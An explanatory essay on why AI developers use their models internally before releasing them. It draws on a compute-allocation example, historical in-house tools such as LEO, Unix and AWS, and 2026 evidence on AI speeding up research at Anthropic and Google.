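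A model normally passes the second test before the third. It can be good enough for staff but too rough to sell, because an engineer who spots its mistakes can benefit from a version that would mislead a customer who doesn't. Employees can also start using a late snapshot from training, while customers have to wait for filters, documentation and support. The company loses sales every week that customers wait, but it loses nothing by letting its staff use the model in the meantime.

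Put this way, the order is not very surprising. Most software companies try out their products on themselves, and somebody inside has to have a product before anyone outside can. The theory is more useful for predicting how long the gap will be. It should be long if the model is very valuable for the company's own research, if release is expensive, or if competitors would gain a lot from access. It should be short if customers will pay well and a competitor is about to offer them something similar. (Companies also delay releases for reasons that are not economic, which can produce the same gap.)

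### Dividing up scarce computing power

A hypothetical company has 100 units of computing capacity to divide between its researchers and its customers. It earns $3 a unit from customers after the costs of serving them. It values the first 20 units used for research at $10 each, because they go to the most promising experiments. It values the next 20 at $5 each and the rest at $2 each.

| Choice | Value to research | Income from customers | Total |
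|---|---|---|---|
| Sell all 100 units | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Keep all 100 units | $420 | $0 | $420 |
| Keep 40, sell 60 | $300 | $180 | $480 |

The firm should keep 40 units and sell 60, since the 41st unit is worth $2 to its researchers and $3 to a customer. So even though the researchers get priority for the chips, customers still get most of them.

The answer depends heavily on the numbers. If the firm had only 30 units, it would keep them all and sell nothing until it had more chips. If the last 60 units were worth $4 each to research, it would also sell nothing. Stix and colleagues expect something like this eventually, with internal use earning far more than selling licenses. A former researcher at a frontier company suggested to Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries.

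Selling the 60 units brings in $180 but means giving up $120 of research, so the firm gains $60 before release costs. If filters, support and legal work cost more than $60 in total, the firm is better off keeping the model to itself, even if the $180 in revenue would cover those costs.

However, the firm can't pay its bills with research value. If it needs $210 in cash, it has to sell 70 units, including ten that its researchers value at $5 each, and its total falls to $460. Interviewees cited financial pressure as a reason for public release in ten interviews, and scarce computing as a reason against it in ten. One startup founder thought people overrated the chance that companies would keep models secret, because the companies have to keep raising billions of dollars and investors want to see revenue grow.

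OpenAI and Anthropic both divide their computing capacity between research and development (R&D) and serving users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, estimates that OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025. R&D had a larger share in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $4 billion on computing for training and research and $1.8 billion on serving users, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled. Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic are $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving users.

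These figures are consistent with a company that serves both sides, but they don't show how much AI developers use their own models. Research and development includes training the models that customers will later buy, and the estimates don't separate out the computing used to run finished models for staff. The capacity is also less flexible than in the example. Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move the computing that serves those customers to research.

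### When internal use has no head start

Some models are of little use to the company that makes them. A model that generates music may attract many subscribers but do nothing for AI research. It resembles the tractor shovel, for which manufacturers made nearly all the innovations von Hippel studied. In his 2005 book, von Hippel also shows that having a manufacturer develop a product can be the cheapest option once enough users want the same thing. Staff will still test a model like this before release, but they have no reason to rely on it for months beforehand.

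The gap can also shrink because release has become cheap. A small update to an existing model may need no new filters or marketing, so customers can have it almost as soon as the staff do. Waiting can also lose the developer money if a competitor is about to launch something similar that will push prices down.

Sometimes a company can't finish a product without customers. Teece advises innovators whose ideas are easy to copy to stay very close to the market until it is clear which design will win. An AI company's engineers are good judges of a coding agent, but they are probably poor judges of a tool for nurses. The company may learn more about the nurses' tool from early outside use than it could from its own staff.

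Finally, internal use can be riskier than selling the model if the model has the kind of access to code and training runs that Kwon and Casper describe. This access is a large part of why internal use is so valuable, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. An agent with permission to change training code could spoil months of work, while a chatbot that gives a customer a wrong answer does limited harm. A careful company might therefore sell a model as a chatbot before trusting it with the company's own codebase.

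## In-house tools that ran ahead of the market

Companies were building tools for their own use and selling them later long before language models existed. Outsiders waited anywhere from weeks to years for these tools. Competition explains little of the wait in the best-known historical cases, though it is the reason AI researchers most often cite for a company withholding a model.

### Machine shops inside other businesses

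In 1820 American factories had almost no machine tools (powered machines, such as lathes, that cut metal into shape). By 1930 metalworking firms had about a million of them (Thomson, 2010, *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*). Specialist suppliers were scarce at first because, until about 1840, machinery cost so much to transport that each maker served a small area and produced a wide range of products (Rosenberg, 1963, *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*). Many of the early advances came from businesses that mainly made something else.

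The Boston Manufacturing Company, a textile firm in Waltham, Massachusetts, had its own machine shop from 1814. The shop later moved to Lowell, passed through other owners and became an independent company in 1845, according to the National Park Service's *Lowell Machine Shop*. It also sold mills elsewhere individual machine tools or everything they needed to equip a factory. Since the shop was independent by 1845, outside mills waited at most 31 years to buy from it. The wait was probably much shorter, because the shop's owners were already building locomotives for railroad companies in the 1830s.

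Brown and Sharpe, a precision metalworking firm, sold its tools almost as soon as it had them. Joseph Brown had tried to specialize in machine tools in the 1830s but found too few customers, so he made clocks and measuring instruments instead. In the late 1850s his firm won a contract to mass-produce sewing machines and needed better tools to make them. During the Civil War, Frederick Howe, who ran a rifle factory, asked Brown to make turret lathes, which carry several cutting tools on a rotating head. Brown made them for Howe's factory and for his own sewing-machine work, and added a turret that turned by itself. Howe also noticed that workers were still making twist drills by hand and asked Brown to mechanize the job. Brown built a milling machine to do it, and the machine became one of the most versatile tools of the period.

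Thomson finds that Brown and Sharpe both used and sold all four of Brown's major inventions. Patents gave the firm some protection, and a gun factory that bought a lathe was no threat to its sewing-machine business. Outsiders could read about the firm's machine tools in its 1868 catalog, which gave them 29 pages and included 68 testimonials and references for the milling machine alone. Other companies learned the firm's methods by hiring its people. Of 106 prominent employees Thomson identified, almost 70% moved to other firms, and Brown and Sharpe often complained about losing them.

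### A computer for a chain of tea shops

J. Lyons & Co., a London caterer that ran bakeries and tea shops, had a great deal of clerical work. In 1947 it sent two managers to the United States to find out whether electronic calculators could help. Our Computer Heritage's *Leo Computers Ltd* recounts that researchers at Princeton told them to go back to England and visit Cambridge University, which was building a computer called EDSAC. Lyons gave money to the project, sent an employee there for six months, and decided that November to have its own version of EDSAC.

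According to Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024), Lyons spent 1948 looking for a contractor to build its computer but failed to find one. It then hired an engineer from Cambridge and set up a workshop on its own premises. The Lyons Electronic Office, or LEO, did its first business job on September 5, 1951, when it calculated the value of a week's output of bread and cakes. It could also work out an employee's pay in 1.5 seconds, which took an experienced clerk eight minutes. Even so, Lyons did not trust it with the regular payroll until December 1953, because most staff were paid weekly and the job had to finish on time.

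Outsiders could use LEO almost immediately. In November 1951 the Ministry of Supply, which equipped the armed forces, offered Lyons £300 for some ballistics calculations, according to Our Computer Heritage's *Programming and software for the LEO I computer* (2011). Later customers included Ford, which used LEO for part of its payroll, and British Rail, which needed the shortest distance between every pair of its stations to calculate fares. Lyons had little reason to turn these customers away, since none of them competed with its cake business.

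Buying a LEO took much longer. Lyons built only one of the original machine. Other companies showed so much interest that it founded a subsidiary in late 1954 to design and sell a new model, LEO II, and the first sales came in 1957. One of the earliest LEO IIs outside Lyons did the payroll for a steelmaker, according to the Computer History Museum's *LEO, The Automatic Office*. Other companies therefore waited two months to get answers from a LEO and about six years to buy one. The second wait was longer because Lyons, a caterer, had to become a computer manufacturer. A company that wanted its own computer might have bought one from someone else in the meantime.

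### Unix and the telephone monopoly

Unix, an operating system whose descendants now run most of the world's servers, began with a few researchers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. They had been working on Multics, a large project to let many people share one computer interactively. By 1969 Bell Labs was pulling out of the project, and the researchers were about to lose the best computing service they had ever had, with no similar service available elsewhere. Ritchie (1980), in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, recalls that they wanted to preserve "a system around which a fellowship could form."

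Management would not buy the group a machine. Ken Thompson, one of its members, had meanwhile written a space travel game that cost about $75 in computer time per session, so he found a little-used PDP-7 minicomputer to run it on. He and his colleagues built the first version of Unix on the same machine, and by the beginning of 1970 they were relying on it for their programming. Ritchie, one of the inventors, describes a group with an urgent practical need, though he was writing a decade later and admitted that old memories tend to take on a rosy glow. The EFF's *Unix and Adversarial Interoperability* (2020) attributes the project to intellectual curiosity, and the group had plenty of that too.

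To get a newer computer, the group promised a system for editing text. In the second half of 1971, three typists from Bell Labs' patent department used it to prepare patent applications. The commercial product the department had been considering could not number the lines on a page as the Patent Office required. The department adopted Unix even though the programmers continued their own work on the same machine, where any test of a new program could crash the system and interrupt the typists.

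AT&T could not sell Unix as an ordinary product because it had settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to stay out of most businesses other than telephones and telegraphs. *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars* (Salus, 2015) notes that Unix therefore counted as a "telecommunications support tool." Unix stayed inside the company until Thompson described it at a conference in 1973. According to a thesis quoted on the Unix history mailing list TUHS (2023), Columbia University received the first educational license that October, and the Rand Corporation became the first commercial licensee in July 1974.

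The settlement can't explain the whole wait, because it was still in force when AT&T licensed Unix, in the same year that Thompson spoke about it in public. Before then, few people outside Bell Labs knew about Unix, and the early versions were very limited. The settlement may even have helped outsiders later. The EFF notes that it also obliged AT&T to share patents and technical documentation, and a company that cannot sell a product loses less by letting universities have it.

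The licenses came with conditions. Organizations other than universities paid $20,000, according to another message in the TUHS archive, which cites a technical memo of the period. A Dutch university's license from December 1974, which Ritchie describes in Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices*, allowed free use within the university but prohibited users from disclosing the system to anyone outside it.

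### Amazon's spare servers

According to a popular story, Amazon bought enough servers to handle the Christmas rush, noticed they sat idle for the rest of the year, and began renting them out. That would make Amazon Web Services (AWS), which now has nearly $129 billion in annual revenue, a clear example of an in-house tool that later reached the market.

Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, has called the story a myth. In a comment that the software developer Willison (2011) quoted on his blog, Vogels wrote that AWS customers would have used up Amazon's spare capacity within two months of the launch. Amazon has an interest in seeming farsighted, so his word alone would not settle the question, but other evidence supports him. GeekWire's *AWS at 20* (2026), based on interviews with early employees, reports that a new engineer received an approved plan for the storage service S3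 in January 2004, more than two years before its launch. The same engineer remembered Andy Jassy, who ran AWS, telling a team of four or five people that they could build a billion-dollar business. When EC2, the service that rents out computing power, later ran short of machines, its manager told his engineers to shut down their test computers to free capacity for customers.

*amazon.com's Journey to the Cloud* (Jenkins, 2011), by an Amazon employee, lists underused hardware among the problems that led the company to move its retail site's web servers to AWS. Amazon finished the move on November 10, 2010, more than four years after AWS opened to the public. If Amazon had been renting out those servers all along, they should not have been underused.

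Amazon did have an in-house need, however. Jassy has said that in 2003 he looked into why Amazon's software projects took so long and found engineers spending months building storage, databases and computing systems from scratch. Amazon could not buy what it needed, and someone at a meeting that summer suggested that other companies probably had the same problem. Former employees dispute parts of this account, particularly whether EC2 came out of Jassy's process or began independently with a small team in South Africa. Amazon could not find Jassy's original planning memo when GeekWire asked for it.

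On any of these accounts, Amazon designed the services to be sold. S3 opened in March 2006, and that August AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta* invited outsiders to a limited test of EC2 at ten cents an hour. Amazon was late to run its own website on the services, and the website benefited because outsiders had already spent four years finding the faults.

An earlier Amazon service did follow the usual order. From 1999, an Amazon team developed internal web services to make the store's features available on mobile devices. These became the basis for a service that opened Amazon's product catalog to outside developers in July 2002. When a manager proposed the service, nearly all the senior leaders in the room opposed it. They worried it would take sales from the existing business and educate competitors. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, overruled them because he wanted to see what developers would do with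 it.

Outsiders could use AWS for years without knowing how well it was doing. Amazon first published separate results for it in April 2015, when it was earning more than $250 million in profit a quarter. Dave Schappell, an early head of product for AWS, had assumed it was losing billions.

### When specialist suppliers took over

An in-house lead doesn't always last. Thomson studied 773 American patents for metalworking lathes and, where he could, classified each by whether its owner sold machine tools or only used them. All three patents he could classify from before 1845 belonged to users. The sellers' share then rose steadily.

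| Period | Share of lathe patents belonging to machine tool sellers |
|---|---|
| 1846–1865 | 26% |
| 1870–1881 | 46% |
| 1890–1901 | 66% |
| 1910–1921 | 69% |

The patent figures probably understate how much users invented, because the federal armory at Springfield invented a great deal but patented little. Thomson counted any business that sold machine tools as a seller, even if it also used them. Part of the increase therefore comes from users like Brown and Sharpe starting to sell tools, rather than from newcomers outcompeting them.

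Much of the change came from the growth of the market. Employment in the American machinery industry grew from about 13,000 in the decade after 1836 to more than 770,000 around 1920, so a toolmaker no longer had to make clocks to stay in business. Rosenberg adds that railroads reduced the cost of shipping machinery, which let a producer specialize in a few machines and sell them across the country. Two Cincinnati firms became important by making little except lathes. Von Hippel would predict this for tools that many users want.

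Specialists also kept working on the same problem. Before 1866, inventors at firms that sold machine tools received 30% of their patents for machine tools. For those who started patenting lathes in 1900 or 1910, the share was 70%. Among inventors at firms that only used lathes, the share never rose much above a quarter. A harvester company might invent a better lathe when it needed one, but its engineers then went back to working on harvesters.

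Even after specialists took the lead, a user could make a very large advance. Around 1900, Frederick Taylor was comparing steels for the machine shops at Bethlehem Steel when he developed alloys that could cut metal at twice the usual speed. Bethlehem bought the patents and began selling the product, but when it sued the country's largest machine tool firm for infringement, it lost and its patents were annulled.

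Lyons lost its advantage for a different reason. Its subsidiary sold 11 of the LEO II and 94 of the LEO III, which appeared in 1962, so there was no shortage of demand. But the subsidiary's managers concluded that they lacked the technical resources to improve the LEO III and then design its replacement. In April 1963 they merged the business with the computer division of English Electric, which knew scientific computing and wanted to get into business computing. Lyons had done well because it understood office work, but designing the next generation of electronics had become the harder problem, which favored a company with more engineers.

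This kind of reversal looks less likely at a frontier AI developer. Lyons and the textile mills made tools to support another business, and eventually it was cheaper to leave the toolmaking to a specialist, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already specialize in making the models they use internally. An outside supplier might still overtake them in supporting software, such as programs for organizing experiments, because many AI companies need similar software and could buy it without revealing their best models.

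### How long outsiders waited

| Tool | First in-house use | First available outside | Wait | Main reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery from the Lowell shop | 1814 | 1845 at the latest | At most 31 years | A mill's workshop gradually became a separate business |
| Brown and Sharpe's turret lathe | Early 1860s | Early 1860s | Almost none | An outside customer had asked for it |
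| Computing time on LEO | September 1951 | November 1951 | 2 months | Customers could use the existing machine |
| A LEO computer | September 1951 | 1957 | About 6 years | Lyons had to found a company and design a new model |
| Unix, for universities | By early 1970 | October 1973 | Nearly 4 years | Few outsiders knew about it, and AT&T could not sell it normally |
| Unix, for companies | By early 1970 | July 1974 | About 4½ years | As above |
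| Amazon's EC2 | November 2010, for the whole retail website | August 2006 | Outsiders went first | Amazon built it to sell |

The dates are inexact because internal use can be counted from different points. For example, Unix's inventors were using it by early 1970, but the first group outside research to depend on it was the patent department, in late 1971. Counting from the later date would shorten universities' wait for Unix to about two years.

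Most of these tools began with a user who had an urgent need and could not buy a solution. Lyons looked for a contractor for a year, the Unix group tried to get a machine through the normal channels, and Amazon's engineers found nothing suitable on the market. The survey evidence on lead users describes much the same conditions. Urgency explains why someone built the tool, but it does not predict how long the builder waited before selling it. Brown needed his lathes as badly as Lyons needed its computer, but he sold them at once.

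The wait depended more on what the customer was buying. Customers couldn't buy a LEO until Lyons started manufacturing them, but they could send in calculations before then. AI developers mostly sell access to models that run on their own or their partners' computers, which is more like selling time on LEO than selling the machine. Waits should therefore be short if there is enough computing power for both staff and customers.

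It also helped that most buyers were not direct competitors. Netflix was a partial exception, since it competed with Amazon in video when it began moving its streaming service to AWS in 2009. But renting servers from Amazon did not teach Netflix how to build a better cloud service, whereas buying an automated AI researcher could help a rival developer build better AI.

### Limits of the comparison

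All of these tools became famous, most of them because their owners eventually let other people have them. A factory that built an excellent machine in 1880, told nobody and scrapped it 20 years later would not appear in the table. Von Hippel observed that factories can keep their equipment secret well, so there were probably many such machines. Secrecy may therefore seem to play a small role in these cases because historians are less likely to hear about tools that stayed secret. A handful of successes cannot show how often companies keep a tool to themselves, or how long it typically takes for others to get one.

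None of these tools did much of the work of designing its own successor, which is the other difference from AI. Unix came closest. At first its developers wrote programs on another computer and carried them to the PDP-7 on paper tape. Once they had written an assembler, a program that turns low-level code into instructions a machine can run, they could develop Unix on Unix. They later used the PDP-7 version to prepare the first version for the newer PDP-11, and justified the new system partly as a tool for writing other software. Machine tools also made parts for better machine tools.

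In both cases, people still had to come up with the ideas. Unix made it more pleasant to write a new file system, but Thompson and his colleagues had designed the first one on blackboards. A better tool saved them some labor but didn't give them more researchers. So when Columbia received a mature system in 1973, it had not fallen hopelessly behind. If an AI model does a growing share of the research, its developer may pull further ahead with every month that outsiders wait, and a delay of a few months could matter more than the four years did for Unix.

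## How AI developers put their models to work on their own research

How much a frontier model can contribute to building its successor depends on the stage of the work. To improve a model, a researcher picks a problem, thinks of an experiment, writes the code, runs it, interprets the results and decides what to try next. Models took over much of the coding first. They now also run experiments and analyze the results, and during 2026 they became good at choosing experiments once someone had set the problem. People still make most of the decisions about which problems are worth solving.

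### Why this work suits early automation

Much of AI research produces results that a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests or what score a training run achieves. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, so anyone can tell whether a new idea helped. METR (2026) used a low-budget version of it to test Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Checkable results let developers train a model on such tasks by rewarding success. They also let staff use the model while it is still unreliable, because a failed attempt usually wastes only some computing time.

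Using a model on the company's own research is also easier because much of the information it needs is "sticky", or hard to transfer elsewhere. The company already has the necessary records, including logs of failed experiments, and its engineers are expert enough to notice when an agent has misread them.

### Two tools that began in-house

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started in September 2024 as a prototype by one employee, Boris Cherny. It ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and could read files and run programs. Anthropic gave its engineers a usable version in November. About 20% of them used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Claude Code is built* (2025). Outsiders got a preview about three months later, on February 24, 2025. Cherny recalled that the company had been unsure about releasing the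 tool at all, since it might be worth more as a competitive advantage if kept internal.

Anthropic reported in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) that after its engineering department adopted Claude Code, each engineer merged 67% more code changes per day into the company's shared code. It also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. More than half thought they could completely hand over at most a fifth of their work. The typical user was therefore still supervising most of Claude's work in 2025.

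Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve needs less supervision because it works only on problems where software can score the answers. Engineers give it a starting program and a way to score each version. Google's Gemini models then suggest changes, AlphaEvolve runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. When Google announced the system in May 2025, it had been using one of the results, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, in its data centers for over a year. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster.

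Google began offering AlphaEvolve to some cloud customers in December 2025, at least 19 months after it had started using the scheduling rule. This gap probably overstates the wait, since the system that found the rule may have been much cruder than the one customers received. The 23% speedup applied to only part of Gemini's training, so it shortened the total training time by only 1%.

### Eight times as much code

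The same problem makes it hard to interpret figures on how much code AI writes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2025 that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code, and Alphabet put the figure at 50% for new code at Google in 2026. An engineer may still have made every important decision about that code. Anthropic gave a more useful number in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, reporting that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

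An eightfold increase in code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and each useful piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. If coding suddenly took no time, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work, which would double both total output and the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code must therefore mean that something else changed. Researchers may be getting real value from the extra code, for instance by running experiments they would once have skipped, or much of it may be worth little.

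Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explored the first possibility. He assumed that a line of code today is as good and concise as one from before 2025, and tried several standard economic models. Under all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. His assumption seems generous, since engineers have less reason to keep code short when a machine writes and maintains it. One reader who replied to Kwa described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones only about as often.

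Asking people how much AI helps them isn't a reliable alternative. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had sped them up. METR (2026) later found signs that AI had begun to save time, but could no longer measure the effect properly because 30% to 50% of the programmers were withholding some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment was therefore probably missing the tasks where AI helped most.

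In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the value of the work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's staff survey is even weaker evidence. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no."

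### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure the models instead of the people building them. If AI is speeding up research, new models should improve on old ones faster than before. METR tested this with unusually good access to Anthropic and published the results on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic also supplied forecasts for a future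 model and its own analyses of how much AI was helping. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on this scale 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

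Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, so someone who could see only the public models would have arrived at a lower estimate.

The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 might arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

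Anthropic's own data provide some support for a figure near two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't fully check its judgment.

METR then guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, and stressed how uncertain this was. The 80% refers only to the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If that pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers had seen "signs of life." Most of the gain therefore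 seems to come from AI helping researchers, which falls short of the full automation people often mean by recursive self-improvement.

Even so, helping researchers enough to double progress would take a lot of help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her argument has three steps:

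1. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the second, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. (If the two had contributed equally, the rate for methods would have to triple.) Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experimental computing matter equally, and the supply of computing doesn't change, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times the labor. Her range of two to three becomes four to nine.
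3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. She therefore suggests that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labor by about ten.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits this calculation. But people have judged their own productivity badly in the past, so the agreement is weak evidence. The result also depends heavily on the starting assumption. If methods are improving only 1.5 times as fast as before, the second step gives 2.25 times the labor instead of nine times.

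### Other causes of the acceleration

METR thought that causes other than AI assistance had probably contributed when Anthropic's progress first sped up in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests one possible cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. Anthropic may simply have started to benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that speedup to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup only in late 2025.

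Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides independent evidence that reasoning models can have this effect. It found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed them to reasoning models. OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 lasted, so a new kind of training can evidently support faster progress for some time, rather than producing a single jump that wears off. That Anthropic's progress has stayed fast for a year is therefore weak evidence that AI assistance caused the acceleration. METR says it had other reasons for crediting AI, but Anthropic redacted them.

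Computing power is a further complication. An unusually large training run can lift one model above the trend, as Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested might have happened with Mythos. METR's data on training compute count against that as an explanation for the whole year. Experiments use computing power too, however, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% gives this too little weight. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

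labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With this formula, doubling the pace of progress through labor alone takes about 3.5 times as much labor. If the company also doubles its research compute, it needs only twice as much labor. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once growth in research compute is included.

Part of this disagreement is about what to credit to AI. Tadepalli expects a company whose researchers become faster to buy more computing power for them, because they have more ideas worth testing. If the company would not have bought those chips otherwise, AI in a sense caused the purchase, even though some of the resulting progress came from the chips. The distinction matters for policy, because a regulator can limit research compute more easily than a model's helpfulness. It matters less for explaining internal use, because the developer gains either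 way by giving its researchers its best model.

A company's benchmark index will also rise faster than general ability if the company trains its models on tasks like those in the index. Under METR's second explanation for the 1.4, other developers may do this more than Anthropic does, but Anthropic may still do it more than it used to. METR also warned that models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement hard to measure. I can't justify a precise estimate, but a real acceleration looks likely, and AI assistance is probably an important cause. The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9.

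### Choosing the next experiment

If models could only write code, researchers would eventually run out of good ideas for them to implement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can also decide which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and kept the details secret so that nobody could train a model on them. The model under test proposed each experiment and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming, so a model could not do well just by being a better programmer.

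Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, within 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for judging the models. The main measure was how much computing a model needed to reach a given score. If the expert used 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model used 20, the model was twice as efficient.

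Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The models' final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have rapidly become better at finding a good solution with little computing, while the quality of their best solution has improved at a steadier rate. Finding good solutions with little computing is still very valuable to a company short of chips.

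Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Most of the better ones combined published techniques, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this is as much evidence about what anyone can do in 40 hours of computing as about the limits of AI. The strongest experts did check their results more carefully, measuring how much they varied by chance and ignoring improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

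### Work without a score

TasteVal gave its participants a problem and a clear measure of success, but real research often provides neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, the drop could have been due to chance. The experts might also have struggled under these conditions, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this.

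Studies suggest that models are even weaker at more open-ended judgment. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which the task was to pick the proposal that experienced researchers would prefer. Human researchers agreed with the test's answers 77% of the time, and models did worse. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

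Some evidence from inside Anthropic looks more favorable to the models. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, the company compared researchers' next steps in real research sessions with steps that Claude proposed. Judges preferred Claude's step in 50% of cases with Opus 4.7 and 60% with Mythos. But somebody had already chosen the project in these sessions, so the comparison is closer to TasteVal than to a test of whether Claude can set a research agenda.

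In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. The studies above broadly fit that description. They also limit what we can conclude from METR's result, since the index measures well-specified tasks and METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to broader work. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) makes the same point but still considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

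The chasm need not hold back AI research as much as it would a field like management consulting, because a few people can choose the problems while models do the experiments. That arrangement works until a shortage of good problems limits progress, and nobody outside the companies knows how close they are to that point.

### Are AI developers lead users?

A lead user has a need before most of the market does and expects to benefit greatly from meeting it. AI developers clearly satisfy the second condition, since they spend so much that even small savings are valuable. Google, for example, saved 0.7% with a single scheduling rule. The benefit would still be large if Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.4 instead of 1.9, or if AI caused only half of the acceleration.

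The first condition fits less well. Claude Code is the best example in its favor, because Anthropic's engineers relied on it about three months before outsiders could, and customers then turned out to want the same thing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release. But programmers elsewhere already wanted help from AI, and GitHub had been selling Copilot, an AI coding assistant, since 2022. Anthropic was early in needing an agent that could handle larger pieces of work with less supervision, but that need differed from other programmers' needs more in degree than in kind.

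AlphaEvolve is harder to judge. Few companies have data centers like Google's, but many have scheduling or design problems whose solutions software can score. Google's decision to offer AlphaEvolve to cloud customers suggests that it expects wider demand, but a preview for selected customers is weak evidence that the demand exists.

A developer controls who gets access to its models, so using a model first doesn't show that it needed the model sooner than others did. A drug company might need a new Claude model just as urgently as Anthropic's engineers do, and might benefit more from it, but it can't build one and has to wait.

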